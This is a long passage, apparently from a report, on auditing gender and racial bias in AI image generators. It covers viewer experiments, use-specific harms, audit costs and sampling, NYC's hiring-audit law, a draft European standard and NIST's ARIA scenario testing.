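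Part of their disagreement is factual, about whether balanced pictures change what girls choose and whether the girls who choose engineering feel misled later. Good evidence on either question could change a teacher's mind.

The rest of their disagreement is about values. The first teacher may think that a school shouldn't present women as exceptions in any job, even if the pictures influence nobody. The second may think that a school shouldn't give a false impression, even a useful one. They could write a use-case profile together, however detailed, and still disagree about whether the pictures should show society as it is or improve on it.

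An auditor can often reach a verdict without choosing between the two teachers' standards. A generator that draws 3% women draws too few by either standard, and one that draws 75% draws too many. Raza and colleagues found that some generators drew no women as software engineers, which would be too few by any plausible standard if the result held up in larger samples. The choice of standard matters only for a generator that draws between 16% and 50% women. The school should still choose before it sees the results, or it may be tempted to pick the standard that its favourite generator meets.

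## Does the harm from a skewed image depend on its use?

The school's choice of standard matters only if the brochure's pictures affect the teenagers who see them. Use-case profiles rest on the further assumption that the same skew does more harm in some uses than in others. Psychologists have run several experiments on how skewed pictures affect viewers, but none of those described here compared the effects of the same pictures in two different uses, so the evidence on that assumption is indirect.

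### What viewers take from skewed pictures

The best-known experiment used ordinary search results, not generated images. In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) had 423 American adults search Google. Two groups looked up 22 occupations per person, one searching for images and the other for text in Google News. A control group searched for unrelated things, such as apples and guitars. Everyone rated which gender they associated with each occupation, from −1 (female) to 1 (male).

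The researchers then averaged the strength of these ratings, ignoring their direction. The average was 0.06 higher in the image group than in the other two groups, which hardly differed from each other. In terms of the share of workers, that is roughly the difference between expecting 65% men in a job and expecting 68%. The gap was much larger for some occupations, such as "model", which the text group rated at −0.32 and the image group at −0.62.

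Participants also took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort words when two ideas, such as "men" and "science", share a key. The image group linked men with science more strongly than the control group did, and the difference was still there three days later. The image group also showed a stronger link than the text group, but that difference could have been due to chance, and Guilbeault and colleagues call their implicit results only suggestive.

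Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested generated images on 100 people. Participants saw photographs of six real people, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, and repeatedly picked the one most likely to be a financial manager. They then looked at Stable Diffusion's pictures of financial managers, 85% of whom were white men. They saw these pictures three at a time for a second and a half, then did the task again.

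White men's share of the choices rose from 32.4% to 38.2%. In a control group that looked at abstract patterns, it fell from 28.4% to 27.3%. The net effect is about seven percentage points, with a plausible range of one to 13. More than half of the white men's gain came from a drop in Asian women's share.

This is a sizeable shift for such brief exposure, but the experiment's design makes a shift likely. People who have just seen a series of pictures labelled as financial managers may report what they saw without changing their minds about the profession. Glickman and Sharot also didn't test whether the effect lasted.

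A larger project found much less. Sim, Brigham and colleagues (2025), in *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans' Implicit Bias*, ran three studies with 1,881 people, who believed they were trying out a new image generator. Participants chose prompts for 12 occupations, such as physicist and nurse, and got four pictures for each. The researchers controlled how many of the four matched the stereotype, then measured how strongly participants linked men with brilliance. A higher score means a stronger link:

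| What participants saw | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects only, such as books and phones | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| No pictures | – | 0.18 | – |
| Four of four match the stereotype | 0.18 | – | – |
| Three of four match | 0.15 | – | – |
| Two women and two men | 0.22 | – | 0.17 |
| None match | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Stereotyped pictures did not raise the score. The result rules out a large increase but not a small one, of up to about 0.16 standard deviations for the most stereotyped set. Sim and colleagues suspect that people already held the stereotype so firmly that a few dozen more pictures made no difference.

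Across three studies, participants who saw pictures that contradicted the stereotype scored an average of about 0.11 standard deviations lower than those who saw only objects. The margin of error was about 0.12, so the true effect could be zero. The first study looked promising, with a difference of 0.29, but the difference was 0.13 in the second and went slightly the other way in the third.

Balanced sets had no effect either, although an earlier experiment with generated faces had found that they made people's answers less biased. One explanation that mostly fits the evidence is that pictures mainly affect what people think about the role shown. Seeing financial managers changes what people say about financial managers, but seeing women as physicists may not change what they think about women and brilliance. If so, auditors should worry most about uses in which viewers then make judgements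 about the role in the picture.

### From beliefs to hiring

Hiring is one such use. In *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) showed 130 people image results for jobs that few Americans know, such as peruker (a wigmaker) and lapidary (a gem cutter), to limit the effect of existing stereotypes. For some jobs, nine in ten of the workers pictured were men, about the mix that Google returned for "person" in Hungary or Turkey. For others, the split was even, as in Iceland or Finland. According to Sim and colleagues, people who had seen the more stereotyped results favoured men more in hiring decisions.

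*Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* reports a similar result from 459 people. Searching for images of occupations increased age-related gender bias in their hiring preferences as well as their beliefs.

The most realistic experiment with generated faces is in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*. Its 570 American participants judged applicants for a customer service job: the same 12 real candidates for everyone, mixed in with eight other profiles. One group saw those eight profiles with photographs of real people, another with retouched versions of the same photographs, and the third with AI-generated faces.

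People who had seen the generated faces put 72.5% of the real candidates through to an interview, compared with 77.4% among people who had seen ordinary photographs. So about one real candidate in 20 missed an interview because the people choosing had seen generated faces. Retouched photographs had no such effect.

However, the researchers had picked the generated faces for their looks. Earlier raters had given them 5.75 out of 7 for attractiveness, compared with 2.99 for the real faces, so an ordinary set of generated pictures would probably have a weaker effect. The generated faces also differed from the real ones in polish and demographic mix, so attractiveness may not be the only cause. The experiment didn't test a skew in gender or race. Pictures could pass the usual audit, a count of men and women, and still have this effect.

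All these experiments measure what people say or choose soon after seeing pictures, and the longest follow-up reported here is three days. The hiring decisions were simulated. The claim that anyone has lost a job or dropped a subject because of a skewed generator is therefore an inference. For it to be true, the shift would have to last and affect a real decision, even when the decision-maker has other information, such as the applicant's record.

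The claim that harm depends on use is also an inference, but it would be fairly cheap to test. Researchers could put the same skewed pictures in a careers brochure, a news story and a recruitment website, and compare what readers of each believe and choose.

### When a picture feeds a decision

Some uses of skewed images, such as police sketches, can harm people without changing any viewer's attitudes. Forensic Sketch AIrtist, the hackathon project that Luna and colleagues cite, was only a prototype, so it isn't evidence of what happens in an investigation.

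At least one police force has since released generated pictures of suspects, the Washington Post reported in December 2025. The sketch artist for the police in Goodyear, Arizona, made the lifelike faces by running hand drawings through ChatGPT. This is safer in one respect than typing a witness's words into a generator, because the artist can first ask the witness about missing details. But ChatGPT may still add things the witness never saw when it makes the drawing lifelike.

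An artist's supervision may not catch every such addition. Raman and colleagues note that research shows human oversight often fails to prevent bias, yet a New York City law on automated hiring tools exempted systems that had it.

A few published sketches can't show whether mistakes fall more heavily on one group. To find out, a police force would have to record how many sketches it released, whom officers stopped as a result, and how closely each sketch matched the person eventually convicted. For now, the case for treating sketches as high-risk rests on how bad a mistake could be rather than on a measured error rate.

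The picture in a job advertisement can do harm in a less visible way, by affecting who sees the vacancy. Advertising platforms predict which users will respond to an advertisement and show it mainly to them. In *Measurement and Analysis of Implied Identity in Ad Delivery Optimization* (2022), Levi Kaplan and colleagues ran advertisements on Facebook that differed in the person pictured, using both stock photographs and computer-generated faces. Facebook showed pictures of Black people more often to Black users, and pictures of older people more often to older users. But it showed pictures of young women disproportionately to men aged 55 and over.

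An invented example shows how a generator's skew could carry over. Suppose an advertisement with a woman in the picture reaches an audience that is 55% women, and the same advertisement with a man reaches one that is 45% women. A recruitment site illustrates its vacancies with a generator that draws men nine times in ten. Women's share of the audience is then:

0.9 × 45% + 0.1 × 55% = 46%

With an even mix of pictures, women would make up 50% of the people who see the advertisements. The skew lowers their share to 46%, so for every 100,000 people who see the advertisements, 4,000 are men instead of women. The 4,000 women who miss out never saw a stereotyped picture, so an experiment on viewers would not detect the harm. The right test is to run the advertisement with the skewed pictures and with an even mix, then compare the audiences.

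In medicine, the most useful test of an image generator may hardly involve looking at its pictures. Raman and colleagues cite research showing that software for detecting melanoma, a skin cancer, is more accurate on lighter skin because its training photographs over-represent lighter-skinned patients. A developer might try to fill the gap with generated pictures of melanoma on dark skin.

Generated training images could easily pass a demographic count and still leave diagnostic software less accurate for darker-skinned patients. Suppose a developer of melanoma-detection software adds enough generated pictures to make half the training set show dark skin, but the finished software misses 10% of melanomas on light skin and 30% on dark skin (these figures are invented). The generator may have drawn the skin tone correctly and the disease wrongly, for example by darkening a picture of a tumour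 on pale skin.

The auditor should therefore train the software with and without the generated pictures, then compare its accuracy on real photographs from patients with different skin tones. The comparison should count healthy patients wrongly flagged as well as cancers missed, because software that flagged every patient would miss no cancers. If the generated pictures improve accuracy for darker-skinned patients and harm nobody else, their share of the training set hardly matters.

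### Four dimensions of harm

These cases differ in more than how bad the worst outcome is. Raman and colleagues separate four dimensions of harm:

- **Severity:** how bad the harm is for a person who suffers it.
- **Voluntariness of exposure:** whether people can avoid the system.
- **Scale of deployment:** how widely the system is used.
- **Distribution of harm:** whether the harm falls mostly on certain groups.

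The list is a proposed way to decide which AI systems regulators should cover. A single threshold, such as one based on computing power, would miss dangerous systems. A program that ranks patients for organ transplants may need very little computing power, but the stakes are high, patients can't opt out, and mistakes can fall hardest on vulnerable groups.

Applied to image generators, the four dimensions give a more complicated picture than a ladder of risk does. The entries here are judgements, not measurements:

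| | Police sketch | Classroom slides | Job advertisement | Training images for diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Wrongful arrest | A pupil rules out a career | A missed vacancy | A missed cancer |
| Can people avoid it? | No | Hardly, since lessons are compulsory | No, since they don't know what they weren't shown | Rarely |
| Scale | Probably hundreds of pictures | Possibly millions of pupils | Possibly millions of users | Every patient the software examines |
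| Who bears it | People who resemble the default suspect | Pupils whom the pictures leave out | Groups the platform passes over | Patients with darker skin |

Stereotyped pictures in classroom slides are more harmful than the slides' "minimal risk" label suggests, because a nine-year-old in a science lesson can't avoid them the way an adult can scroll past them on a website.

The list leaves out whether the harm can be put right, which Raman and colleagues mention as part of human-rights assessments. A teacher can replace a slide in a minute, but an innocent person may spend months clearing their name after an arrest, and the harm from a late diagnosis may be impossible to undo. Taking this into account moves police and medical uses back up the ranking.

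### Millions of slides against a few hundred sketches

One serious objection to risk tiers concerns scale. A classroom or stock-picture tool in the lowest tier may reach millions of people, while a police tool in a much higher tier makes a few hundred pictures a year. If total harm is what matters, auditors who follow the tiers may audit the wrong product most carefully.

The objection depends on how often the skew causes harm. In an invented example, a police force makes 300 sketches a year, and one in 100 leads to a wrongful arrest, for a total of three. A classroom tool reaches five million pupils. If its skew puts one pupil in 10,000 off a suitable career, that is 500 people, which many would think worse than three wrongful arrests. But if it puts off only one in ten million, the expected number is 0.5.

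Researchers can't distinguish these two rates by experimenting on viewers, because detecting an effect on one pupil in 10,000 would require following millions of children for years. The experiments also don't settle whether the effects of repeated exposure accumulate. In another of their studies, Glickman and Sharot asked people whether groups of faces looked happy or sad on average, then showed them the verdict of an AI that leaned towards "sad". Participants' own "sad" answers rose from 51% in the first round to 61% in the last, even though they gave each answer before seeing the AI's. This suggests that repetition matters, but a picture on a slide is much less explicit than a verdict. Sim and colleagues' explanation for their result suggests that repetition may matter less, since people who already hold a stereotype may have little left to absorb.

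The objection therefore shows that a low chance of harm to each person is a poor reason to stop auditing a tool with an enormous audience, though it doesn't prove that classroom tools do more harm than police tools.

Supporters of tiers can reply that a tier's criteria can include audience size. Under a profile, a small classroom tool could start in the lowest tier and move up when it reaches a set number of pupils or a ministry adopts it for a national curriculum.

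The published profiles only partly address audience size. Luna and colleagues accept that audience reach affects harm, and they describe "scale and visibility" as the defining feature of their card for media and health. In their education card, they tell auditors to adopt stricter protocols if a system moves into wider public use or higher-stakes work. But they don't specify in any of the cards how large an audience is too large, who should track its size, or how soon a new audit must follow. A company could grow from one school to 10,000 without the education card ever clearly requiring it to act.

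A numerical threshold would help, though it would be partly arbitrary. Raman and colleagues favour thresholds that change as evidence comes in, which suits a field where nobody yet knows the rate of harm. A threshold applied to each product separately could also miss a large combined audience. A thousand worksheet tools with 500 pupils each could all stay below it, even though the one generator behind them drew the same male scientists for half a million children. Someone would have to add up the audience across every product built on the same base model, and only the model's provider is likely to know which products those are.

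A bigger audience justifies a more precise audit, because a small skew that wouldn't matter in one school could matter across a country. Cutting the sampling error from five percentage points to one raises the number of pictures an auditor needs from about 385 to about 9,600, which would be a burden for a single teacher but not for a company with five million pupils. A national classroom tool still shouldn't need the same kind of audit as a police force, because it has no witness descriptions to check its pictures against.

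## Can use-specific audits be compared, paid for and enforced?

Someone who agrees that the use should determine the audit may still doubt that this would work in practice. If a national classroom tool and a police sketch tool need different audits, somebody has to write both, pay for them, and make sure each company runs the right one.

### A shared core and a module for each sector

The most obvious worry about use-specific audits is that their results couldn't be compared. If every deployer writes its own prompts, one company can report that 45% of the nurses in its images are men, and another that 88% of its images of scientists match the request. A buyer can't tell from those figures which product is better.

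One way to make use-specific audits comparable is to split each audit in two. Every product is tested on a common core, with the same prompts, number of pictures and labelling method, and on a module for its sector, such as health, education or advertising. An outside body writes the modules and keeps them fixed, so every health product is tested with the same health prompts. Deployers can add their own prompts, but they report those results separately because nobody else has run them.

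The core should contain whatever a machine can count reliably. According to ExecutiveGov, a draft NIST guide on benchmarks advises testers to write down what they want to measure before they choose a test. It also notes that automated benchmarks work best on structured, checkable tasks that stay the same over time, and less well on subjective judgements. A core could reasonably include the share of women in pictures of plumbers, but assessing whether a leaflet makes a disabled patient look pitiful needs a module and human judges.

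Suppose a hospital group wants a tool to illustrate its patient leaflets and has reports on two products. Each figure in this invented example comes from 385 pictures:

| Test | Product C | Product D |
|---|---|---|
| Core: share of women in neutral pictures of 20 jobs | 46% | 35% |
| Core: correct pictures when the prompt states a gender (worse-served gender) | 83% | 92% |
| Health module: "a woman doctor" comes out as both a woman and a doctor | 78% | 94% |
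| Health module: "a patient in a wheelchair" has a wheelchair | 71% | 70% |

The buyer should first check that the reports describe the product on sale, with the same version, prompt rewriter and filters. The core results can then rule out a product with a serious general fault. They rule out neither product here. C comes closer to an even split, and D follows instructions better.

The hospital's designers nearly always specify who should be in a picture, so D's 16-point lead on women doctors matters more to them than C's lead on neutral prompts. The one-point difference on wheelchairs is well within the margin of error of about six points. Both products get nearly three in ten wheelchair requests wrong, so if the hospital decided beforehand that it needs 85% on every line, neither passes. The hospital then has to keep looking or pay someone to check those pictures.

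The hospital can't compare D's 94% with another tool's 90% on the education module, because the prompts are different. Only scores on the core can be compared between sectors. This is a real loss, though a hospital seldom needs to compare its leaflet tool with one for drawing school worksheets.

Developers can still train on published prompts, but replacing them all every year would make it impossible to tell whether a product had improved. Exam designers have the same problem and often repeat some secret questions from one year to the next, and an audit body could do the same. If a product's score jumps on the public prompts but not on the secret ones, its developer has probably trained it on the public ones.

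### The price of precision

A separate audit for each use also needs a lot of pictures. To estimate a share to within a margin *e* at 95% confidence, the auditor needs

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / e²

pictures, where *p* is the true share. Nobody knows *p* in advance, so auditors use the worst case, 0.5. With a margin of five points, the formula gives 3.8416 × 0.25 / 0.0025 = 384.16, or 385 pictures.

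At 385 pictures per prompt, three use-case profiles with 40 prompts each need 3 × 40 × 385 = 46,200 pictures. If the auditor also wants to measure how well the generator follows requests, each prompt also needs a version that asks for a woman and another that asks for a man, which triples the total to 138,600.

The cost in money depends on the provider, the picture size and who does the labelling. At assumed prices of 4 cents a picture and 5 cents a label, with three people labelling every picture, each one costs 19 cents:

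| Audit | Pictures | Generation | Labelling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompts only | 46,200 | $1,848 | $6,930 | $8,778 |
| With versions for each gender | 138,600 | $5,544 | $20,790 | $26,334 |

Labelling makes up nearly four-fifths of the cost in both rows. A company with five million users can afford to run either audit and repeat it after each update, but a five-person firm may not be able to. These totals also exclude the wages of the people who design the audit and interpret the results.

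Automatic labelling would make audits much cheaper, but Lyu and colleagues found that none of the seven automatic labellers they tested reproduced the true level of bias. A firm that uses one should at least have people label a random sample of the same pictures.

Sharing a core saves money without this risk. If the three profiles share 20 of their 40 prompts, the auditor needs 80 different prompts (20 + 3 × 20) instead of 120, and 30,800 pictures instead of 46,200. The saving is greater when many deployers use the same generator with its default settings, because the provider can run the core once for all of them. A deployer that adds its own rewriter or filters would have to run the core again.

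### What pooling saves and hides

The most tempting way to save money is to pool the prompts. If the auditor makes ten pictures for each of a profile's 40 prompts and reports only the average, the 400 pictures are enough to estimate that average to within five points. Three profiles would need 1,200 pictures, which would cost $228 at the prices above.

Ten pictures per prompt give a margin of error of about 31 percentage points, so the auditor learns very little about each one. Opposite skews in different prompts can also cancel out in the average.

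Hiring software provides a real example of this. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied about 4 million job applications processed by the vendor pymetrics, whose software scores applicants on how they play online games. Overall, the software recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the four-fifths mark.

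The researchers then examined each position separately, as American guidelines on discrimination require. In 10.62% of positions, the software recommended Black applicants at less than four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group, a gap too large to attribute to chance. Those positions drew about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. An earlier study by pymetrics researchers had reported only totals and found no cause for concern.

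Pooling also makes the result look more precise than it is. The margin of five points applies to the 40 prompts in the test, but a buyer wants to know about the thousands of prompts that users will type. In the worst case, where every prompt gives only men or only women, 40 prompts amount to 40 coin tosses, and the margin is about 15 points. Making another 10,000 pictures from the same prompts wouldn't reduce it. A NIST publication on statistical models for AI testing addresses this sort of mistake. ExecutiveGov reports that common benchmark practices often mix up different measures of performance or fail to quantify uncertainty properly.

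So an auditor who has to pool should use many prompts with a few pictures each. Bouchard did something similar with language models, using 1,000 prompts with 25 responses each where enough prompts were available.

A two-stage audit can find many of the gender-skewed prompts that pooling hides. The auditor first makes ten pictures per prompt and flags any prompt where eight or more show the same gender. This flags a prompt that really gives 80% men about two-thirds of the time, and a balanced prompt about one time in nine. The auditor then makes 385 new pictures for each flagged prompt. If 15 of the 120 prompts are flagged, the audit needs 1,200 + 15 × 385 = 6,975 pictures, about 15% of the 46,200 needed to make 385 for every prompt.

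The second stage has to use new pictures. Chance will have made some prompts look worse than they are, and reusing the pictures that got them flagged would carry that error into the final estimate.

### Products with no single use

A use-specific audit depends on the auditor knowing what the product is for. ChatGPT has no single profile, because the same person may use it for a birthday card, a lecture slide and a job advertisement. The provider can't write a module for every use or know in advance which uses will matter.

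But it can find out what people ask for. A random sample of 1,000 requests is enough to estimate the share of any common type of request, such as pictures of one person at work, to within about three percentage points. The auditor can then weight the core results to match these shares and choose modules for the most common uses.

Random sampling is likely to miss rare uses, which may be the most dangerous. Suppose one request in 10,000 is for a picture of a criminal suspect. A sample of 1,000 requests has about a 10% chance of including at least one. OpenAI counts 4 billion images a week across its products, and at that rate 400,000 of them would show suspects. The provider therefore also has to search its logs for high-stakes uses, for example by looking for words such as "suspect", "witness" and "melanoma", and test those uses even though they hardly affect the average.

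Reading people's prompts intrudes on their privacy. Users ask for portraits of a dead parent, posters for an HIV support group or cards with a child's name and school, and some upload photographs. Deleting names doesn't always protect people, because the remaining details may identify them.

A provider can reduce the intrusion by having software sort the requests inside its own systems and giving the auditor only a count of each type. The auditor then writes new prompts to match. The categories need to be quite detailed, since a single "programming" category would hide the gap between GPT Image 2's pictures of people programming alone and together. But more detailed categories contain fewer requests, and a category with only three may reveal who made them.

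This arrangement also prevents outsiders from checking the sorting. An independent auditor could compare a few hundred original prompts, ideally from users who have agreed to this, with their categories. That seems a fair compromise for a large public product. For a tool used only by clinics treating a stigmatised illness, it might be better to rely on made-up prompts and accept a less accurate audit.

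Monitoring after release can catch changes in the product and in how people use it, but small samples make it slow. Suppose a company labels 400 pictures a month and the share of women drops from 40% to 35%. A comparison of one month with the next has a margin of error of about seven points, so the company would probably miss the drop. Comparing the six months before the drop with the six months after could detect it, but by then a classroom tool might have been in use for a whole school year.

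Openly released models are harder still to audit, because someone who runs Stable Diffusion at home sends no prompts to its developer, which leaves no logs to sample. The developer can run the core test before release, and whoever builds a product from the model can run the module for that product. Raman and colleagues also count model-sharing sites such as Hugging Face as providers, because they make models available to others. Such a site could show core test results on each model's page, which would at least warn people choosing among thousands of fine-tuned versions. Nobody would audit private use at home, and there is probably no practical way to do so.

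### Who decides which audit applies?

A company that must audit its image generator for the intended use can describe that use in milder terms. The maker of a suspect-sketch tool, for example, might call it "creative illustration software". A company might also accept the right profile but choose the prompts on which its generator does best. Vladimirova and colleagues acknowledge this second risk in their proposal for standard reporting.

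New York City has tried a use-specific audit law, though for hiring software rather than image generators. Under Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, employers that screen candidates with certain automated tools must have an independent auditor test each tool every year for differences by sex and race, using a single metric. Employers must also notify candidates and publish a summary of the audit.

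The metric is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. The four-fifths rule uses the same ratio. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a ratio of 0.3 complies with this law as long as it publishes the figure, though other laws still forbid discrimination.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search for these audits in late 2023 as if they were looking for jobs. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to candidates.

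Those numbers suggest widespread noncompliance but can't prove it. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers can therefore use the same software while only one needs an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether its use is covered. When Wright and colleagues wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

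Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't tell whether an employer is breaking the law or isn't covered by it. The published evidence was also unclear. One employer posted an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that the law didn't cover its tool. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York.

Employers with bad results also have a reason not to publish them: a discrimination case can cost much more than the maximum fine, which Wright and colleagues put at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. In the audits they found, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. This may be because the tools were mostly fair or because employers with unfair tools didn't publish their audits.

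### One metric, many ways to calculate it

A later and larger collection gives a less flattering picture. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, found 116 audits published up to early November 2024, and 53% of them had at least one ratio below 0.8. (This isn't a contradiction, since a single audit contains many ratios.)

Auditors calculated even a simple metric in different ways. The metric is a group's rate divided by the highest rate, so it can never correctly exceed 1. Yet 54% of the audits had a ratio above 1, mostly because auditors disagreed about which groups to include when finding the highest rate. The law also allows invented test data when an employer has too little of its own. In at least one case, the auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the scores gave no information about the hiring tool.

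Employers may also pool their data with other employers that use the same tool. Readers often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer whose website carried the audit. The pymetrics study showed that a pooled ratio can look acceptable even when the results for particular jobs are bad.

Missing information was a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 45 of 100 applicants from one group and 50% of the most selected group, for a ratio of 0.9. If another 50 applicants of unknown race all belonged to the first group and were not selected, that group's rate would be 45/150, or 30%, and the ratio would be 0.6.

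Gerchick and colleagues ran this calculation on the published figures and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They accept that the calculation rests on an unrealistic assumption. When they instead divided the unknown applicants among groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure was 28%, which still leaves a lot of doubt for an audit meant to reassure people.

### Enforcement in New York

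The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144, and until recently it mostly waited for complaints. This was unlikely to work well, because rejected applicants usually can't know whether software played a part in the decision.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. City officials had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring software, and 75% of the calls never reached the department that enforces the law.

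The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised that, where appropriate, its staff will interview people and ask for demonstrations of the tools. This matters for self-classification because an official who watches a recruiter use the software can judge whether the employer's account of it is true.

The department now has more means to do this. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division, and a commissioner, Sam Levine, with a reputation for aggressive enforcement. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine wants to use existing laws more. But pricing and subscriptions are also high priorities, and the department's growth isn't yet evidence that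 more employers are publishing audits.

### What carries over to image generators

If a law made audits depend on how much a police force relies on a generated sketch, the force would have a reason to describe the sketch as a minor aid. It would be better to define the use by facts that outsiders can check, such as who buys the tool, whether its pictures go into case files, and how many people see them.

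Companies that think they are exempt should have to publish a short statement of their reasons. Publishing nothing would then be a violation, and a regulator could investigate a false statement. Gerchick and colleagues make three recommendations for employers' audits that would also suit image audits: employers should submit their audits to the enforcing agency, the agency should publish them all in one place, and old audits should stay available, because some companies had replaced the previous year's audit with a new one at the same web address.

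The deployer could submit a large pool of real requests and let an outsider pick the test prompts at random, which would limit the deployer's ability to choose easy ones. Suppose the pool has 200 requests, and the generator produces 20% women on half of them and 50% on the other half. The average across the pool is 35%. A deployer that picks its own 40 prompts can take them all from the second half and report 50%. If an outsider picks the 40 at random, the result will nearly always be between 30% and 40%. The deployer could still rig the pool, so the auditor would need to compare it with the product's logs.

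Labels are also missing in some picture audits, such as the one with the masked surgeons. The auditor should report a range instead of dropping the unclear pictures.

Audits of image generators could avoid some of New York's problems. Researchers can't run 1,000 invented applicants through an employer's private software, but anyone with a subscription can send 1,000 prompts to a public image generator. Most of the evidence on skewed images comes from outsiders who did this. They would therefore be much more likely to expose a company's misleading audit of a public product. Outsiders can't run such tests on tools that only police forces or hospitals can use, where the stakes are highest.

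The metric transfers only to requests that name a group, because pictures from neutral prompts have no equivalent of applicants. Hiring audits are also backed by discrimination law, so a bad ratio can lead to a lawsuit, whereas a brochure with too few women in it rarely breaks any law. Deployers of image generators may therefore have less to fear from publishing a bad result, but they also have less reason to act on it.

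### A European draft with room for local choices

Two official projects try to combine a common method with choices that depend on the use. The European one is prEN 18283, a draft standard on managing bias in AI systems. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are preparing it as part of a set of standards that companies may use to show that they comply with the AI Act. At the end of 2026 it is still a draft. The German standards body DIN dates the English version November 2026 in its entry for the standard, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

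The draft covers concepts, measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias, including bias in the data and in the design of the algorithm. Its scope includes bias that the provider and deployer do not want "according to their specification of the AI system". This would let a school and a statistics office treat different things as bias, but it could also allow the kind of self-classification that weakened New York's law. Unless the detailed requirements limit what companies may specify, a company whose generator draws only male engineers could specify it as a tool for "typical" pictures of engineers and find no unwanted bias.

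*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (CEN-CENELEC, 2025) describes a fast track in which a draft that does well in its public enquiry can skip the formal vote, and any comments wait for the next version. The two bodies call this exceptional and temporary. If it applies to the bias standard, companies could be working to a first version that critics have already objected to.

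*Standardised bias?*, an analysis of standards bodies' role in the AI Act, questions whether this kind of standard-setting is feasible and legitimate. Its doubt about legitimacy seems right for reference distributions, because a technical committee has no special authority to decide how many engineers in a picture should be women. The doubt seems much weaker for rules about sample sizes, refused requests and labelling errors. A standard that covered only those would have prevented several of the failures in New York.

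### NIST's scenario tests

The American project is NIST's Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI programme, or ARIA. Testers begin with a scenario in which people would use the system. Whatever the scenario, they then examine the system at the same three levels, which NIST's *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI* lists as model testing, red-teaming (in which people try to provoke failures) and field testing.

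For a tool that makes hospital leaflets, model testing could consist of the core and the health module. Red-teamers would try to get demeaning pictures of patients. In the field test, hospital staff would make real leaflets while observers recorded which pictures they kept. The field test would catch problems that prompt tests miss, such as a designer who rejects every picture of an older woman.

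Five organisations took part in a pilot of ARIA, which covered language models but not image generators. NIST (2025) published the results in November 2025, and according to NIST, a planning manual for running similar evaluations followed on 18 September 2026. The manual is a guide, not a pass-or-fail standard, so buyers of image generators can borrow the method but can't yet ask for an ARIA score.

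The programme uses "measurement trees" to combine many detailed scores into a few broader ones, and those into one overall score. According to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, the inputs include experts' annotations and feedback from the people who tried the system, and a reader can look at the overall score or at a specific behaviour.

Such a tree would suit a core with modules, as long as buyers also read the scores below the top one. In the hospital's example, Product D got 92% of stated genders, 94% of women doctors and 70% of wheelchairs right. The average is just over 85%, so D would pass the hospital's 85% mark at the top of the tree while leaving out the wheelchair in three of every ten pictures that needed one.
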